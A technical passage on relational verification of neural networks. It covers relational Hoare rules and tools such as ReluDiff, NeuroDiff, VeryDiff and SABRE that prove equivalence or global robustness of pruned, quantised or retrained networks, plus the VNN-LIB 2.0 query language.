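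If the precondition P guarantees that two if-then-else statements take the same branch, we can use a rule that considers only two cases. Otherwise we have to use one-sided rules, which split on one program's branch without advancing the other program. Two ReLUs therefore need two cases if we know that their inputs have the same sign, and up to four if we don't.

Self-composition needs no relational rules. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, use it to check non-interference, which requires that a program's public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs. Non-interference compares two runs with different secrets. Self-composition turns it into a property of one run by placing a renamed copy of the program after the original, so ordinary Hoare logic can check it. Reid, in *Secure information flow by self composition*, notes that this method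 can verify programs that simpler type-based checks reject, such as `output := secret; output := 0`, which leaks nothing. The formula with one copy of the encoding per network call applies self-composition to neural networks.

A product program also represents two runs by a single one, but it is more flexible because it may interleave their steps. The merged network that computes f(x) − g(x) is a product program because we can evaluate it layer by layer, with both halves available at every stage.

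Alignment, the choice of which steps to put side by side, affects how much we have to prove. Suppose we want to show that two runs of Hoare's division program with the same x and y produce the same quotient. If we run one copy after the other, we need the full invariant x = r + y·q for each, and then an argument that the quotient and remainder are unique. If we run both loops in step, we need only the invariant that the two runs agree on r, q and y, and the proof requires no facts about division.

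D'Osualdo, Farzan and Dreyer point out that a program's full functional correctness is usually much harder to prove than a relation between runs. Nagasamudram, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall*, add that for similar programs a good alignment can greatly simplify the intermediate conditions, sometimes enough for a solver to handle them.

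Alignment simplifies proofs but does not make more relations provable in principle. Nagasamudram, Banerjee and Naumann (2025) explain in *Alignment Complete Relational Hoare Logics for Some and All* that, if the underlying Hoare logic is complete, reasoning about one program followed by the other is enough to prove any relation that holds between every pair of runs. For networks, which have no loop invariants to simplify, alignment improves precision. Simple bounds on the difference between two neurons can preserve information that separate bounds on each neuron lose.

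### Relational rules for two networks

Let the two networks have the same number of layers and of neurons in each layer. We write z = Wx + b for an affine layer of the first and z′ = W′x′ + b′ for the same layer of the second. Here x and x′ are whatever the previous layers produced. Subtracting gives

z − z′ = Wx − W′x′ + (b − b′)

If we subtract Wx′ and add it again, this becomes the affine rule:

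**z − z′ = W(x − x′) + (W − W′)x′ + (b − b′)**

The first term passes on the existing difference, and the other two add the difference that this layer creates. Paulsen and colleagues derive the same rule for networks without biases, with the subtraction reversed. Using the rule with intervals requires bounds on x′ as well as on x − x′, so the conditions between layers must bound the values of one network as well as the differences.

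For a ReLU, suppose that the difference d = z − z′ lies between l and u. Then

**min(0, l) ≤ ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) ≤ max(0, u)**

To prove this, first suppose d ≥ 0. Then ReLU(z) ≥ ReLU(z′) because ReLU never decreases, and ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(z′) + d because max(0, z′ + d) ≤ max(0, z′) + d. The difference after the ReLU therefore lies between 0 and d. If d < 0, swapping the two networks shows that it lies between d and 0. In both cases, the difference stays within the stated bounds.

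If we know only l and u, no tighter interval is possible, because the ReLUs pass the difference on unchanged when both inputs are large and positive, and reduce it to 0 when both are negative. Bounds on the inputs themselves can give a tighter interval. Paulsen and colleagues distinguish nine cases, according to whether each of the two ReLUs is always active, always inactive or undecided. Suppose z′ lies between 1 and 2, so that the second ReLU is always active, and d lies between −5 and 1. The difference after the ReLUs is max(0, z′ + d) − z′, which equals max(d, −z′). Since z′ is at most 2, this difference is at least −2, whereas the simple rule gives a lower bound of −5.

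The sequence rule joins the layers. We can apply it to f and g, where g(x) = ReLU(1.9x) − ReLU(x) and both networks receive the same x between −1 and 1:

1. The inputs are equal, so their difference is 0.
2. In the first layer the weights are (2, 1) and (1.9, 1). The affine rule leaves only the second term, so the differences are 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and 0.
3. The ReLU rule keeps these two intervals.
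4. Both output layers subtract the second neuron from the first, with identical weights. The difference of the outputs lies in [−0.1, 0.1].

This proves that f and g are 0.1-equivalent without any case splits. Analyzing the two networks separately cannot prove it. Even with the exact ranges, [0, 1] for f and [0, 0.9] for g, subtraction only bounds f − g to [−0.9, 1], because this includes the case where f is at its lowest and g is at its highest on the same input.

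The exact range of f(x) − g(x) is [0, 0.1], so the relational rules still lose some precision. The bound −0.1 comes from x = −1, where the inputs of the first pair of ReLUs are −2 and −1.9. Both ReLUs return 0 there, but the rule does not use the signs of the inputs. Splitting the interval at x = 0, as in the earlier proof, restores the exact range.

When a network is compared with itself, every W − W′ and b − b′ is zero, so the rules give a difference of exactly 0 at every layer, whatever the size of the network. Paulsen and colleagues tested this case, and their tool found the proof in less than a second. ReluVal, a tool for single networks that they applied to a merged copy of the pair, timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly, another such tool, could not prove the property. The researchers also rounded the weights of a small network with two inputs to whole numbers and bounded the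 change in the output. Subtracting the output ranges that ReluVal computed for each network separately gave [−25.76, 22.93], whereas one pass with relational rules gave [−0.53, 6.81].

Depth works against these rules. Let e be the largest difference before a layer and r the largest absolute value of any entry of x′. After the layer, the difference is at most

‖W‖·e + ‖W − W′‖·r + ‖b − b′‖

where the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute weights, and the norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry. The ReLU rule never increases this bound, but it may not decrease it either. If ‖W‖ is 2 in ten successive layers, an early difference of 0.001 can grow to a bound of 1.024 even if the two networks have identical weights from there on. The true difference may stay far smaller, since differences that reach a neuron along several paths can cancel.

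### Chains of networks

Two further rules treat whole networks as single steps. One bounds the total error over a series of updates by the sum of the individual errors. If f is within ε₁ of g on X, and g is within ε₂ of h on X, the triangle inequality puts f within ε₁ + ε₂ of h on X. Engineers who prune a network and then round its weights can therefore bound the error of each step separately, perhaps with different tools, and add the bounds. The combined bound is proved only for inputs that both proofs cover.

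For a single output, adding signed intervals can give a tighter bound than adding absolute errors. Suppose f − g lies in [0, 0.1] and g − h lies in [−0.1, 0]. Then f − h lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so f and h differ by at most 0.1, whereas adding the absolute errors gives a bound of 0.2.

Errors do not simply add when one network feeds another. Let f₁ be an encoder and f₂ a decoder, and replace them with g₁ and g₂. Then

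‖f₂(f₁(x)) − g₂(g₁(x))‖ ≤ ‖f₂(f₁(x)) − f₂(g₁(x))‖ + ‖f₂(g₁(x)) − g₂(g₁(x))‖

The second term is at most ε₂ if the two decoders are ε₂-equivalent on every output of g₁. The first term is the difference between f₂'s outputs on two slightly different inputs, which global robustness bounds. If f₂ changes its output by at most L times the change in its input, the total error is at most L·ε₁ + ε₂. For example, if the encoders differ by at most 0.01, the decoders differ by at most 0.02, and L = 5, the total error is at most 0.07.

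### Carrying a property from one network to another

Suppose we have proved that f's outputs on X lie in a set S, and that g is within ε of f on X. Then every output of g on X is within ε of some point of S, because for any x in X, f(x) is in S and g(x) is within ε of f(x).

In our example, f(x) lies between 0 and 1, so g(x) must lie between −0.1 and 1.1. This bound is correct but loose, since g's actual range is [0, 0.9].

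For a linear postcondition we can calculate the enlargement exactly. If f satisfies c·y ≤ t, where c is a vector of coefficients, and each output of g is within ε of f's, then

c·g(x) = c·f(x) + c·(g(x) − f(x)) ≤ t + ε(|c₁| + … + |cₘ|)

The margin lemma is a special case. "Class i beats class j" compares two scores with coefficients 1 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 2, hence the 2ε in the lemma. A property that involves more outputs or larger coefficients needs more slack because this sum is larger.

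We can also use the rule backwards. If g has to satisfy S, we prove that f satisfies a smaller set that stays inside S after enlargement. This helps when a company derives many versions from one network. The company proves the difficult property once, with some slack, and then only has to prove that each new version stays close to the original. If a version differs from the original by more than the slack allows, the rule doesn't establish whether it satisfies S, and the company has to verify that version directly.

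### When the layers do not match

The affine rule contains W − W′, so the two matrices must have the same shape. Paulsen and colleagues assume networks with the same structure that differ only in their weights. This covers rounding and retraining. It also covers the removal of single connections or whole neurons, if we keep them in the smaller network with all their weights set to zero.

A distilled network usually has a different number of layers or neurons than its teacher. We can make the shapes match by adding unused neurons, or layers that copy their input, since a ReLU copies any value that is not negative. Even then, the rules are useful only if corresponding neurons have similar values.

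We can see this by comparing f with a copy whose two neurons are swapped. The original has first-layer weights (2, 1) and output weights (1, −1), and the copy has (1, 2) and (−1, 1). They compute the same function, so the true difference is 0.

In the first layer, the rules compare 2x with x, and x with 2x. Both differences lie in [−1, 1], and the ReLU rule preserves this bound. In the output layer, the first term of the affine rule contributes [−2, 2]. The output weights differ by (2, −2), and the second version's neurons have ranges [0, 1] and [0, 2], so the second term contributes [−4, 2]. The total is [−6, 4]. Analyzing the two versions separately gives a tighter bound here, since even the crude range [−1, 2] for each version puts the difference in [−3, 3].

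Putting the neurons back in the same order restores the exact answer, 0. Two separately trained networks may have no matching order, because one may spread over many neurons what the other computes in one. Self-composition still applies, since it needs no correspondence between the networks, but the solver then has to search the branches of both without small differences to guide it.

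## Algorithms that bound the difference between two networks

One pass of the relational rules gives a bound on the difference between two networks, and this bound is often too loose to prove the property. Tools for pairs of networks usually tighten it with branch and bound, which is a loop:

1. Bound the difference over the current input region. If the bound is within ε, the region needs no more work.
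2. Otherwise, run both networks on some concrete inputs from the region. If one of them breaks the property, report it and stop.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two and return to step 1 with each part.

When no parts are left, the tool has proved the property. If time runs out first, it returns "unknown". The tools differ mainly in how they compute the bound and in what they split.

### ReluDiff

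The earliest of these tools, ReluDiff (Paulsen and colleagues, 2020), keeps an interval for the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons. In their small example, the second network is a copy of the first with its weights rounded to whole numbers, and the inputs satisfy 4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 6 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5. The top neuron of the first layer receives 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ in the original and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the copy. The copy's value minus the original's is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies in [0.5, 1.1]. The bottom neuron receives 1.1x₁ + x₂ in the original and x₁ + x₂ in the copy, so the same difference is −0.1x₁, which lies in [−0.6, −0.4].

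The ReLUs are applied next. The bottom neuron's input is always positive in both networks, so the ReLU leaves its difference unchanged. The top neuron's input can be positive or negative, so the difference after the ReLU may shrink to 0 but cannot exceed 1.1, and its interval becomes [0, 1.1]. Continuing in this way to the output gives the bound [−0.53, 6.81] mentioned earlier. Merging the two networks into one and analysing the result with ReluVal, a tool for single networks, gives [−21.36, 19.13].

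If the bound is too wide, ReluDiff tests a fixed number of inputs and then halves the range of one input variable. It chooses the variable by comparing the gradients of the two networks, because a variable that influences both networks strongly and almost equally contributes little to their difference. ReluVal would choose the variable with the greatest influence on the output. In another example from the paper, x₁ has a range of width 1.5 and x₂ has a range of width 1. The first network's output changes by 1.1 per unit of x₁ and by at most 0.5 per unit of x₂, so ReluVal would split x₁. The gradients of the two networks differ by 0.1 for x₁ and by up to 1 for x₂. Multiplying these differences by the widths gives 0.15 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so ReluDiff splits x₂.

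Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 842 properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and human activity recognition. It proved 745 of them, and no other tool they tested proved more than 413. The other tools were built for single networks, so the comparison mostly shows how poorly such tools handle pairs. Each property concerned only one output, the score of the target class.

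### Sloping bounds

An interval does not record how a difference depends on the input, so differences that ought to cancel in later layers do not. We can keep some of this information by using sloping lines as bounds. If the inputs of two ReLUs differ by d, and d lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then the difference between their outputs is

- at least l(u − d)/(u − l)
- at most u(d − l)/(u − l)

Suppose two neurons each differ from their counterparts in the other network by the same amount d, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and the next layer subtracts one neuron from the other. With intervals, each difference after the ReLU lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so the subtraction gives [−0.2, 0.2]. With sloping lines, each difference lies between (d − 0.1)/2 and (d + 0.1)/2, so the subtraction cancels d and gives [−0.1, 0.1].

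NeuroDiff (2020), the successor to ReluDiff, uses a more general form of this idea. Paulsen and Wang treat the difference after the ReLUs as a function of two quantities, the input of one ReLU and the difference d. The function's graph is a surface with four flat pieces. ReluDiff encloses this surface between two horizontal planes, while NeuroDiff tilts the planes to fit the surface more closely.

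NeuroDiff can also represent the difference at a hidden neuron with a symbolic variable, such as x₃, and carry it through later layers. If x₃ and −x₃ then reach the output along different paths, they cancel exactly, along with any error in the bounds on x₃. Adding a variable for every undecided neuron would take time and could reduce the overall benefit, so NeuroDiff uses heuristics to choose which neurons get one.

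Paulsen and Wang show the effect of each step on a network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and a copy with rounded weights:

| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate symbolic bounds for each network, subtracted | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| Tilted planes | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| Tilted planes and named neurons | [−1.65, 1.18] |

The NeuroDiff paper reports that, on 49 networks for the same three kinds of task, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate.

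### VeryDiff and its three zonotopes

VeryDiff, the tool of Teuber and colleagues, replaces intervals and planes with zonotopes. A zonotope writes the value of every neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Affine layers keep this form exactly. An undecided ReLU with input z between l and u needs a new symbol e for the error:

λz − λl/2 − (λl/2)·e,  where λ = u/(u − l)

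We can follow this on the two networks from before, f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(1.9x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. The zonotopes are

f: 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.5e₁ − 0.25e₂

g: 0.45x + 0.225 + 0.475e₃ − 0.25e₄

Subtracting g from f cancels most of the x term, but the four error symbols are unrelated, so their ranges add up. The difference is therefore bounded only by [−1.5, 1.55].

VeryDiff computes these two zonotopes and a third one for the difference between the networks. Before the ReLUs, the two networks differ by 0.1x at the first neuron and by 0 at the second. After the ReLUs, VeryDiff bounds the difference at the first neuron by 0.05x + 0.05e₅, and the difference at the second is still 0. The outputs therefore differ by 0.05x + 0.05e₅, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1].

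The difference zonotope needs a new symbol in only three of the nine cases for a pair of ReLUs: the one where both are undecided, and the two where one is undecided and the other is active.

If the bound is still too wide, VeryDiff halves the input box along the dimension it estimates to have the most influence. The estimate includes indirect influence, since a smaller input range can also settle some undecided ReLUs. In our example, one split at x = 0 settles all four. Subtracting the separate zonotopes of f and g then gives the exact range, [0, 0.1], without tracking the difference. Tracking is therefore worthwhile only if the tool would otherwise need many splits.

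VeryDiff is sound but incomplete. Splitting a box often enough can make the bounds as accurate as we like, but they may never become exact. If the true maximum difference is 0.1, VeryDiff can eventually prove a limit of 0.11, but it may split forever without proving a limit of exactly 0.1.

### One joint encoding for both networks

Complete methods split on the ReLUs instead of the input box. A mixed-integer program gives each undecided ReLU a switch a that is either 0 or 1. If the input z lies between l and u, the output v must satisfy

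v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ u·a,  v ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These constraints force v = z when a = 1 and v = 0 when a = 0. To check ε-equivalence, we encode both networks with the same input and use the solver to find the largest and smallest difference between their outputs. The solver uses branch and bound too. It first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1 to get a quick bound, then fixes switches one at a time until the bound is good enough. The tool MILPEquiv uses such an encoding.

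NNEquiv, the tool from the 2021 paper on geometric path enumeration, follows a set of inputs through both networks. Whenever a ReLU's input changes sign within the set, NNEquiv splits the set where the sign changes. Both networks are linear on each final piece, so a linear program can find the largest difference between their outputs there. For f and g there are only two pieces, x ≤ 0 and x > 0. For larger networks the number of pieces can grow exponentially, like the number of switch combinations.

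Neither tool makes use of the fact that the two networks have similar weights.

### What difference tracking contributes

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with both tools and with two general verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which they ran on a merged network. α,β-CROWN was the fastest tool in the 2024 competition for neural network verifiers. All tools ran on a single processor thread with a two-minute limit per query.

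The aircraft queries use 45 ACAS Xu networks with five inputs and hidden layers of 50 neurons. Pruning removed between 5 and 30 per cent of the neurons, and the pruned network's outputs had to stay within 0.05 of the original's on the input regions of the standard ACAS Xu properties. The digit queries use one network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and pruning removed 5 per cent of its neurons. The outputs had to stay within 1 of the original's on inputs near each of 100 reference images. In some queries every pixel could change by up to a set limit, between 3 and 6 grey levels, and in others 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value.

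| Tool | ACAS Xu (306 queries) | MNIST (701 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 proved, 153 refuted | 352 proved, 62 refuted |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 proved, 150 refuted | 175 proved, 110 refuted |
| Marabou | 110 proved, 109 refuted | 10 proved, 24 refuted |
| NNEquiv | 37 proved, 142 refuted | 0 proved, 103 refuted |
| MILPEquiv | 16 proved, 3 refuted | 7 proved, 28 refuted (first 400 only) |

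On queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was faster than α,β-CROWN by a median factor of 15 for ACAS Xu and 517 for MNIST. Teuber and colleagues warn that the MNIST figure may be exaggerated, because they configured α,β-CROWN to spend 80 per cent of its time refining neuron bounds. Running on one processor thread probably also disadvantaged α,β-CROWN, since it can use graphics processors.

Tracking differences contributes little to VeryDiff's lead on ACAS Xu. When Teuber and colleagues switched off the third zonotope, which tracks these differences, VeryDiff proved 149 properties instead of 150 and was usually slightly faster. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so halving the input box quickly produces regions small enough for simple bounds to work. This no longer works on MNIST, where the networks have 784 inputs. There, VeryDiff proved 352 properties with the third zonotope and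 23 without it, and the version without it failed completely on the larger regions.

A second comparison suggests that using zonotopes matters less than tracking the difference in some form. NeuroDiff's implementation checks only one output, so Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff on this easier property. On 1,089 MNIST queries, for networks with up to three layers of 1,024 neurons, VeryDiff proved 457 properties and NeuroDiff proved 410. VeryDiff also found 242 counterexamples, compared with NeuroDiff's 48.

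α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than VeryDiff on MNIST, probably because it first searches for them with the methods of adversarial attacks. An engineer who expects the property to fail should therefore start with such an attack. It is also worth running any reported counterexample through the networks. On 13 queries, Marabou returned a spurious one where all the other tools had proved equivalence.

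Heavier changes make the problem much harder. Teuber and colleagues also removed 21 or 51 per cent of the weights from MNIST networks and retrained them. In 3,200 queries about these networks, again with a tolerance of 1 and a two-minute limit, VeryDiff proved 484 properties, refuted 310 and left about three quarters undecided. Without difference tracking, it proved 106 and refuted 154.

### Classifiers benefit only above a confidence threshold

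Teuber and colleagues prove that finding a violation is NP-complete for both ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to choose the same class. In practice, however, tracking the difference between the networks does not help with Top-1 equivalence.

Suppose that f prefers class i to class j by a margin m, and that the difference zonotope shows that this margin is at most r lower in g. The margin in g is then at least m − r. Top-1 equivalence covers every input with m ≥ 0, so the margin in g is only guaranteed to be at least −r. This doesn't prove equivalence unless r is 0, which is rare if the two networks differ at all. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to any method that tracks differences, whatever kind of bounds it uses.

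δ-Top-1 equivalence covers only inputs that f classifies with confidence κ or more. For κ = 0.9, m is then at least about 2.2, as calculated earlier, so a value of r below 2.2 is enough for a proof.

VeryDiff checks both properties with linear programs. For each pair of classes i and j, it maximises j's lead over i in g, subject to the constraints of the difference zonotope and the condition that f scores i above every other class by the required margin. If the maximum is never positive, no input that meets the margin changes from i in f to j in g. Five classes require 20 such programs for each input box.

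The experiments support the argument. On 2,400 Top-1 queries about the retrained MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved 1,401 properties with difference tracking and 1,433 without it. On 1,199 queries about the networks with 5 per cent of their neurons removed, it proved 885 with tracking and 895 without. Tracking took time that VeryDiff could have used for more splits.

To test δ-Top-1 equivalence, Teuber and colleagues trained four networks to sort particle jets into five classes. The networks had 16 inputs and either two hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons or four hidden layers of 20. They removed 10 to 50 per cent of the neurons and retrained for up to one pass through the data, producing 40 pruned networks. They tested these with every combination of five box sizes and eight thresholds, from 0.5 to 1 − 10⁻⁷, for a total of 1,600 queries, each limited to ten minutes.

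VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries. This is not surprising, because pruning had greatly reduced the accuracy of some networks, from about 75 per cent to 33 per cent in the worst case. Of the other 173 queries, VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries that both proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.

These 77 proofs are not independent, because a proof for one box and threshold also covers every smaller box around the same centre and every higher threshold. Difference tracking explains little of VeryDiff's lead in this count, since VeryDiff proved 73 properties without it. But tracking helps at the thresholds people would want to use. For one network with 10 per cent of its neurons removed, VeryDiff with tracking proved agreement above a confidence of 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without tracking, it had covered only 19 per cent of the box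 after ten minutes and four times as many splits. The three properties that VeryDiff proved only without tracking all had the threshold 1 − 10⁻⁷, which excludes nearly every input.

The linear condition that replaces softmax caused few problems. It produced a spurious counterexample on 62 of the queries, but further search found a genuine one on 52 of these. The method that Athavale and colleagues used for single networks is much coarser. With five classes, it effectively lowers every threshold by at least a third, so a threshold of 0.99 becomes less than 0.66. With a threshold of 0.99, VeryDiff's condition admits no output with a confidence below 0.96.

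Teuber and colleagues also tested networks that distinguish two varieties of rice from seven measurements, again with a limit of ten minutes. For networks that were pruned but not retrained, VeryDiff proved 236 of 640 properties with tracking and 200 without. For retrained networks, it proved 347 of 1,152 with tracking and 339 without. Retraining changes all the weights a little, and the advantage of tracking shrinks as the total difference in weights grows. The advantage was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for networks with two, because the errors from undecided ReLUs accumulate from layer to layer. Teuber and colleagues therefore suggest adding neurons to existing layers, rather than adding layers, when a network will need an equivalence proof.

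### Quantised networks

If quantisation rounds only the weights, the result is still a ReLU network, and all of these tools apply. Many quantised networks also round the neurons' outputs so that the hardware can calculate with small integers. Rounding is a step function, which the ReLU rules do not cover.

We can extend the difference rules to include it. If the possible values are a distance s apart, rounding to the nearest one changes a value by at most s/2, so we widen the difference interval by s/2 on each side after every rounding. Suppose s = 0.01 and the absolute weights into each neuron sum to 3. Ignoring any change in the weights, the difference is at most 0.005 after the first hidden layer, 3 × 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.02 after the second, and 0.06 at an output that the network does not round. (This assumes that no value is too large for the hardware to represent.)

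This bound is pessimistic because rounding errors often cancel. A mixed-integer program can represent rounding much more precisely, but it needs an extra integer variable n for each neuron. It requires the unrounded value to lie within s/2 of n·s. QEBVerif (2023) is a verifier designed for quantised networks, and Teuber and colleagues describe it as sound and complete. They left it out of their comparison because it does not apply directly to pruned or retrained networks.

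### Two copies of the same network

Global robustness compares two runs of one network on slightly different inputs. The affine rule is simpler here because W and W′ are equal. If a layer's inputs differ by Δ, its outputs before the ReLU differ by exactly WΔ. The difference starts at up to ε in every input and the layers only propagate it, whereas in equivalence proofs it starts at 0 and each layer adds to it.

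The tool RaVeN (2024) bounds these differences layer by layer. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* explains that RaVeN uses the two sloping lines given above to bound the difference after a ReLU. It also uses the bounds on each separate neuron, since the difference must be 0 if both copies of the neuron are inactive. RaVeN makes a single pass without splitting, so it cannot tighten a bound that is too loose.

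RABBit (2024) added branch and bound for a different relational property. It deals with universal adversarial perturbations, where the same disturbance makes a network misclassify many images. RABBit splits on the sign of a single neuron's input, as verifiers for single networks do.

SABRE, the tool presented in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, splits on the sign of d, the difference between the inputs to the two copies of a neuron. The difference after the ReLU always lies between 0 and d, which linear constraints can express once the sign of d is known. This range is narrower than the space between the sloping lines that bound the difference without a split, so each split removes some of the error. For a tiny network in the paper, splitting one neuron in the usual way bounds the output difference by [−0.15, 0.15], while splitting on the difference gives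 [−0.067, 0.15].

For each subproblem, SABRE solves linear programs for the largest and smallest output difference. These programs contain the constraints for both copies, the bounds on the differences and the signs chosen so far. If the bound is too loose and the solution is not a real counterexample, SABRE chooses another difference to split on. Trying every split would take too long, so SABRE uses the dual of the linear program, a second optimisation problem whose value also bounds the output difference. The dual's objective is a sum that includes separate terms for each neuron, which lets SABRE quickly estimate how much each split would improve the bound and pick the one with the largest estimated improvement.

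### Why SABRE remains incomplete

Splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input makes that ReLU linear and removes its error. When SABRE splits on the sign of a difference d, however, an undecided ReLU remains undecided, and the split only establishes that the difference after the ReLU is between 0 and d.

Our network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) shows how SABRE can get stuck. If two inputs x and x′ between −1 and 1 differ by at most 0.1, the outputs also differ by at most 0.1, because f(x) equals ReLU(x). Suppose we want to prove the weaker bound 0.15.

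Let h = x − x′. The inputs of the two pairs of ReLUs differ by 2h and h, so the sign of h determines the sign of both differences. If h ≥ 0, the difference after the first pair lies between 0 and 2h, and the difference after the second pair lies between 0 and h. Subtracting them allows an output difference of up to 2h, which is 0.2 when h = 0.1. The constraints on the separate neurons do not rule this out. For example, with x = 0 and x′ = −0.1, they allow ReLU(2x) to be 0.5 and ReLU(2x′) to be 0.3, although the true values are both 0. SABRE has no signs left to split on, so it cannot prove a bound of 0.15. Splitting on the signs of x and x′ instead makes every ReLU linear and proves a bound of 0.1.

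SABRE could split on both kinds of sign, but its developers decided against this for now. They argue that hard problems usually have more differences to split on than the time limit allows, so the time is better used on the splits that improve the bound most.

### SABRE on 817 problems

The developers tested this choice on 817 global robustness problems. SABRE first runs RaVeN and starts splitting only if RaVeN fails. RABBit handles a different property, so they built two stand-ins for it that split on single neurons. ClasIS chooses the neurons as a verifier for single networks would, and DualIS chooses them with SABRE's estimates. A third variant splits on differences chosen at random. The last four columns of the table count only the problems that each method solved and RaVeN did not.

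| Dataset | Neurons | Problems | Time limit | RaVeN | SABRE | ClasIS | DualIS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 min | 42 | +67 | +12 | +9 | +44 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 min | 31 | +54 | +23 | +27 | +44 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 min | 23 | +27 | +6 | +8 | +11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 30–120 min | 10 | +23 | +28 | +31 | +8 |
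| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 30–120 min | 9 | +33 | +24 | +23 | +9 |

RaVeN with SABRE solved 319 problems (39 per cent), compared with 208 for RaVeN with ClasIS and 213 for RaVeN with DualIS. On ACAS Xu and both MNIST networks, even splitting on random differences worked better than splitting on carefully chosen neurons. Random choices worked badly on the two colour image datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, so SABRE's selection method matters a lot there.

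The "global" proofs for the image networks cover only small regions of the input space. For ACAS Xu, the two inputs could lie anywhere in the operating ranges of the original benchmark, as long as they differed by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, both inputs had to lie within 2/256 to 12/256 of the same reference image in every pixel, and to differ from each other by at most 1/256 to 3/256. A proof that covers every such pair is much closer to local robustness than to a guarantee about all images.

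On CIFAR-10, splitting on single neurons was better overall, and the size of the allowed difference explains much of this. When the two images could differ by 1/256, SABRE solved 5 additional problems, while ClasIS and DualIS solved 16 each. At 2/256, SABRE solved 10, ClasIS 8 and DualIS 11. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the others 4 each. If the inputs differ very little, the sloping lines are already close together, so splitting on the sign of a difference removes little error. The CIFAR-10 network also has more undecided ReLUs than the other convolutional networks, and SABRE's splits leave those undecided.

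SABRE's advantage grew when more of the input could vary. On 45 problems where an eighth of the input dimensions could change, SABRE solved 41, ClasIS 39 and DualIS 40. When half of them could change, SABRE solved 35, ClasIS 20 and DualIS 18. When all of them could change, SABRE solved 24, ClasIS 15 and DualIS 17. Over the same range, the average number of undecided ReLUs, out of 2,068 in the two copies, rose from 17 to 406.

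The developers also searched for the largest difference between inputs for which each method could prove robustness. On many of the ACAS Xu and fully connected MNIST problems, only SABRE proved robustness for any difference above zero within the time limit. On the colour images of GTSRB, SABRE and ClasIS each did better on five problems. These mixed results suggest that combining both kinds of split could help, which the developers list as future work. They would need a rule for when to switch between the two kinds, and they think SABRE's dual estimates could provide it, since these already include terms for both.

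## The query languages that verification tools read

VeryDiff and SABRE check only the few relations that their developers built into them. A general verifier such as Marabou or α,β-CROWN can check any property written in its input language, so that language limits which relations users can check without building a new tool.

The standard language is VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and the solver looks for an input that satisfies all of them. To prove a triple, we again write a query that describes a violation and check that it is unsatisfiable.

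Unlike an SMT formula for a network, which contains all the network's weights, a VNN-LIB query leaves them in a separate network file, normally in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. Engineers can therefore verify the same file that they run.

### The faults of version 1.0

In version 1.0, names that begin with X stand for the network's inputs and names that begin with Y stand for its outputs. Operators come before their arguments:

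```
(assert (>= X0 0.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

For a network with one input and two outputs, this query tests whether some input between 0 and 1 gives class 0 a score no higher than class 1's.

*VNN-LIB 2.0*, the 2026 paper on the foundations of the new version, lists four faults in version 1.0, including three omissions. The old version had no formal grammar, so solver developers implemented incompatible variants. It had no numeric types, so users could not state whether they wanted a proof about real numbers or about the floating-point numbers that computers use. It also had no formal semantics to define exactly what a query means, so nobody can prove that a solver answers a query correctly or that a program that simplifies queries preserves their meaning.

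The most serious fault of version 1.0 for relations between networks is that it assumes a single network with one input and one output. Users worked around this by merging networks into one ONNX file. For ε-equivalence, the merged network computes f(x) − g(x). For monotonicity, it contains two copies of f and takes one long input that holds both copies' inputs.

Merging has two drawbacks. First, the solver receives one large network with no information about which parts are copies of each other. If both runs of f cover the same range of inputs, each neuron has the same bounds in both copies, but the solver computes them twice. Second, engineers no longer verify the files they run. If a faulty script subtracts f from itself instead of subtracting g, the solver will report that f and g are equivalent, whatever g computes.

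### Declaring several networks

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. A query now begins with a version number and one or more network declarations, and the assertions follow. In the grammar that *VNN-LIB 2.0* defines, the declaration of a network that classifies small images of traffic signs could look like this:

```
(declare-network f
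  (declare-input image float32 [16,16])
  (declare-hidden code float32 [64] "encoding")
  (declare-output scores float32 [43]))
```

Each variable has a name, a numeric type and a shape. The input `image` has 16 × 16 pixels, the output `scores` contains one score for each of 43 classes, and `code` contains the values of 64 neurons inside the network.

Users specify which ONNX file belongs to f when they run the solver, not in the declaration, so they can apply the same query to every retrained version of the network. If a network has several inputs, the solver matches them to those in the file by order. The type checker detects a mix-up between an image and a list of ten numbers, but not a swap of two camera images of the same size.

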